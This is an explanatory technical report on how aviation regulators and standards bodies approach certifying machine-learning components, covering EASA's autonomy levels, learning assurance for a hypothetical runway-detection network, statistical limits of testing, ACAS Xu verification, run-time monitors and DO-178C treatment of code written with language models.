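In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they leave to people. A Level 0 system analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system works with little or no human intervention while it operates.

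If the runway network only outlines the runway on the pilots' display, it is Level 1. If it steers the aircraft while the pilots watch and can take over, it is Level 2. On a cargo aircraft with nobody at the controls, it would be Level 3. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

EASA has set out its ideas in a series of concept papers. The first, previewed in 2021, dealt only with Level 1 (Aviation Today, 2021). The second, issued in March 2024, added Level 2 and covered only machine learning. In it, EASA cautioned that its objectives were not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", although it may refer to them in individual certification projects. One of the paper's worked cases, a camera-based landing aid from Daedalean, resembles the runway network.

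The agency also expected to restrict learned components that contain level A or B software or hardware until it had more experience with the technology. Under such a restriction, the runway network could be level C at most, so it couldn't be the only protection against a hazardous or catastrophic error.

EASA (2026) released a third issue in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The issue adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the issue's opening chapters, describes a proposed credit for "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic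 failure conditions.

The manufacturer might argue, for example, that the runway network prevents more accidents in fog than it causes. But before any airline had used the network, the manufacturer would have to estimate how many accidents it would prevent. The essay mentions one way to build up experience, "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather data.

EASA's only formal proposal for rules so far is NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to AI in all industries. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes both supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, such as a runway marked on an image. In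 unsupervised learning, the program looks for patterns in unmarked data.

Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not responded to the comments by September. A second proposal is supposed to apply the general requirements to each area of aviation. EASA says it may amend rules including those on aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes, along with all related certification specifications.

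The FAA is at an earlier stage. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a plan for developing methods and doesn't include compliance guidance for applicants. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, but doesn't specify which assurance levels either kind may have. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports the agency's view that the industry has no method for assuring the safety of AI. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) notes that the FAA gives no dates for AI milestones, while EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

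According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI early and to agree on a route to certification. The agency also intended to take part in these projects directly instead of leaving most of the checking to the manufacturer's own engineers.

Both authorities are likely to rely on a standard that SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019, which first examined why existing standards don't fit machine learning (SAE International, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, 2021). The committee then completed a seventh draft of the new standard, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification*. It opened the draft to public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*,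 2025).

That month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were still aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. The committee planned to limit the first edition to supervised learning, with all training finished before the component enters service. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. It also describes AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic", which is a poor description of a network whose training has finished.

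### Learning assurance, step by step

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the way down and verification on the way up. EASA adds a second V and calls the result a W. In the first V, developers prepare the data, train the model and check it. In the second, they turn the model into software or hardware for the aircraft and check it again.

Developers start by defining the conditions in which the network has to work, which EASA calls the "operational design domain". For the runway network, these might be distances from 300 metres to 5 kilometres, a descent angle between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees, and daylight without snow on the ground. The definition partly replaces tracing, because a reviewer who can't connect an output to a rule can still check that the image came from conditions the developers had declared and tested.

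Writing this definition is hard because a system requirement might mention "approaches in rain", but the developers have to decide how much water on the lens counts as rain and how strongly a wet runway may reflect the sun. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving little guidance on how to translate requirements into such details and none on which tools or methods to use. EASA had commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP from Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis to find practical methods. EASA has published the project's final report, but research findings are not yet an accepted means of compliance.

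The next requirements are that the image data be correctly labelled and represent the whole operating domain. Suppose six conditions matter, such as distance, light and rain, and the developers divide each into five ranges. That makes 5^6, or 15,625, combinations. A million images spread evenly would give 64 for each combination, and 64 images without an error show only that the network fails on less than about 5% of images in that combination. Real images are not spread evenly, because some combinations rarely occur.

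Labeling errors limit what a test can show. If the people who label the images sometimes mistake a taxiway for a runway, the network may learn the same mistake, and it will pass any test whose labels contain it.

The developers then train the network. They record the data, the network's design, the settings and the random starting weights so they can repeat the training and explain later changes. Usually they train many versions and choose one.

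To check generalisation (performance on new data), developers test the chosen version on images they did not use to train or choose it. They should split the data by landing, not by image. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network could score well through memorisation. Using the test set to choose a version also weakens the evidence. If developers try 100 versions on a million independent images and pick one that makes no errors, the 95% upper limit on its error rate rises from 3 × 10^-6 to 7.6 × 10^-6, because testing more versions makes it more likely that one passes by luck.

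Finally, the developers verify the network as installed. They often train it with 32-bit numbers and then round the weights to 8 bits so that it runs faster in the aircraft. If the 8-bit values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a weight of −0.0382 becomes −0.0392. Because rounding makes similar small changes to millions of weights, the developers have to repeat the tests with the rounded network on the aircraft's own processor.

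### Which DO-178C objectives still apply

Developers can satisfy DO-178C in the usual way for the program that runs the network, but not for the weights. The objectives divide roughly as follows, though the authorities and the joint committee may draw some of the lines differently:

| Conventional software | Runway network |
|---|---|
| Plans, quality assurance, control of versions and changes | Still apply, and now also cover data sets, training settings and weights |
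| High-level requirements that trace to system requirements | Still apply, with the operating domain and required accuracy added |
| Derived requirements go to the safety assessment | Still applies, for example if the developers exclude snow |
| Low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from | Requirements for data and training replace them for the weights |
| Review of code against low-level requirements | Still applies to the program, while reviews of data and training records replace it for the weights |
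| Every test must pass | A measured success rate on separate images replaces this for the network's accuracy |
| Structural coverage | Still applies to the program, while coverage of the operating domain replaces it for the weights |
| Tests of timing and memory on the target computer | Still apply |

The success rate is probably the weakest replacement. Developers find and correct the error when a conventional program fails a test. If the network misses a runway, they can add similar images and retrain it, but retraining changes all the weights, and the new network may fail on images that the old one handled correctly.

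### What a million images can show

Suppose the testers run the finished network on a million independent images and it makes no errors. By the same calculation that applies to software failure rates, they can be 95% confident that it errs on no more than 3 images in a million. The camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, so this result still permits

3 × 10^-6 × 36,000 ≈ 0.1 errors per hour.

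That is a hundred million times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The network may be far better than this, but the test can't show it. To support a figure of 10^-9 per hour, the testers would need about 10^14 images without an error, which would take three billion hours to collect at ten images a second.

It is also unrealistic to assume that the images are independent. A million images might come from 1,000 landings, each filmed for 100 seconds. If the network tends to fail for a whole landing at a time, perhaps because of low sun on a wet runway, the testers effectively have only 1,000 observations. They could rule out only error rates above about 3 images in 1,000.

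Counting landings makes more sense. If those 1,000 landings are a fair sample, the testers can be 95% confident that the network errs on no more than about 3 landings in 1,000, however its errors cluster. For conditions tied to landing, the limit is 10^-9 per landing, which is still about three million times lower. If all the landings were at ten airports, the effective sample may be even smaller. Even if ten randomly chosen airports had no problems, about a quarter of all the others could still have them.

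Designers can filter the output over time, for example by acting on a runway position only after five consecutive images agree. If errors were independent, the probability of five in a row would be (3 × 10^-6)^5, or about 2 × 10^-28, which is low enough to solve the problem.

But low sun lasts longer than half a second. Suppose each wrong image has a 90% chance of being followed by another that is wrong in the same way. Errors then come in runs that average ten images, and a run begins about once in 93 hours. About two-thirds of the runs reach a fifth image, so a wrong position passes the filter about once in 140 hours. The filter does little about long errors, which are more dangerous than the brief ones it handles well.

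If the network gives a dangerous output on up to 3 landings in 1,000, other equipment or the crew must therefore catch all but about one in three million of those outputs. Test flights couldn't measure that success rate either, so the manufacturer would need a second channel simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. ARP4754's usual combinations would allow a level A conventional channel alongside a level C network if the two are independent.

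### ACAS Xu

Researchers have come much closer to proof with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated a table that scores each of five instructions, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", for many combinations of distance, angle and speed. The table is too large for many aircraft computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to reproduce it, which cut the memory needed from more than 2 gigabytes to less than 3 megabytes.

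This task suits a neural network better than finding runways does, because the table specifies what the network should do. The network also has only a few inputs, which makes mathematical proof feasible.

Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked 45 such networks, each with 300 units and therefore 2^300 conceivable patterns of zero and non-zero outputs. Once a pattern is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, which a solver can handle. Their tool splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, which avoids going through the patterns one by one.

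They proved for 42 of the networks that if an intruder is straight ahead, approaching fast and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, the network never ranks "clear of conflict" first. Testing could not establish this for every value in that range. But the tool timed out on another property and found an input that violated a third.

Even the successful proof covers only one instruction in one region, so it doesn't show that an aircraft following a series of instructions will avoid a collision. Such proofs may also assume exact arithmetic, whereas the installed program rounds its results.

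In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues kept part of the original table as a fallback. They divided the possible inputs into small regions and tried to prove for each region that the network's instruction agreed with the table. The system uses the network only where the proof succeeds, and uses the table elsewhere. If the proof fails for 5% of a 2-gigabyte table, the system has to store 100 megabytes of table along with 3 megabytes of networks, so the memory falls by a factor of about 20 instead of the several hundred possible with the networks alone.

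The runway network can't use this design because there is no table of correct answers for every possible image. Proofs about image networks usually concern narrower properties, for example that a slight change in brightness won't move the detected runway. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes great potential for machine learning in collision avoidance and autonomous flight control, but also uncertainty about how to certify such uses with confidence.

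### Run-time monitors

Without a proof, designers can add a monitor that checks the network during flight and switches to a simpler system if it detects a problem. One kind of monitor checks whether the input image resembles those in the operating domain. Another compares the network's output with separate data, such as the runway's surveyed position and the aircraft's position from satellite navigation.

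An input monitor can't catch errors on ordinary-looking images, and it may raise many false alarms. Suppose one landing in 1,000 is outside the operating domain, and the monitor detects 95% of these but gives false alarms on 1% of normal landings. In 100,000 landings, it would give 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, and miss five cases. If pilots abandoned a landing at every warning, about ten of every eleven abandoned landings would be unnecessary.

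Comparing the network's position with the satellite navigation position is a stronger check, because an engineer can specify exactly when the two disagree. But a manufacturer might want the network because satellite signals can be jammed, and during jamming the monitor would have no satellite position to compare. The aircraft would then have to abandon the landing or rely on the network alone.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby favour simple, conventional "guards" to check learned components, because they consider it infeasible to understand those components thoroughly. But they doubt that designers can always build a guard without machine learning, since a guard often has to perceive the same surroundings as the component it checks. A second neural network trained on similar images may perform poorly on the same images, just as separately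 written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

The fallback also needs time to work. An aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute reaches the ground from 100 feet in less than nine seconds, less time than a Boeing test pilot needed to respond to the MCAS failure in a simulator. EASA acknowledges that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself and wants applicants to show that the person's role is workable.

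Monitors can still be useful despite these objections. If a monitor has a clear rule and an independent sensor, much of the safety argument can rely on it, as in the example of the hypothetical flight control computer. The argument is much weaker if the monitor has to interpret the camera images itself.

### Conventional code written with AI help

A manufacturer might also use a language model to write the flight control computer's monitor program. The saved output is ordinary source code. Reviewers can read it and trace it to requirements, and testers can measure its MC/DC. The aircraft carries the version that the developers verified, so it doesn't matter that the language model might write different code the next day.

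DO-178C can therefore apply to code written by a language model without learning assurance. The model counts as a development tool, and for AI tools in general, EASA keeps the usual choice between verifying a tool's output and qualifying the tool. Qualifying a language model to TQL-1, so that developers could skip the code review for a level A program, seems infeasible because nobody can trace the model's own behaviour to requirements.

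The weak point is the lack of independence when the same model writes both the code and the tests. Suppose the model misses the words "in either direction" in the requirement for comparing the two channels. It writes code that detects only differences above +2 degrees, then writes tests with differences of 0 and +3 degrees. The code passes with full coverage, but the monitor would not detect an equally large error in the other direction. A tester who worked separately from the requirement would probably try −3 degrees and find the mistake. Asking the same model again would be a poor substitute for the independent check that level A requires.

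The same concern applies to dissimilar channels. If two teams use the same language model to write their programs, the programs may share its mistakes, even if the teams never communicate. The manufacturer would have to count the model as a possible common source of error when it claims the channels are independent.

AI help also shifts work from programmers to reviewers. If a model writes in an hour what used to take a programmer a month, reviewers have much more code to check in the same time. They also have to notice any behaviour the model added without a requirement, like the three-second delay at power-up that a programmer might have added.
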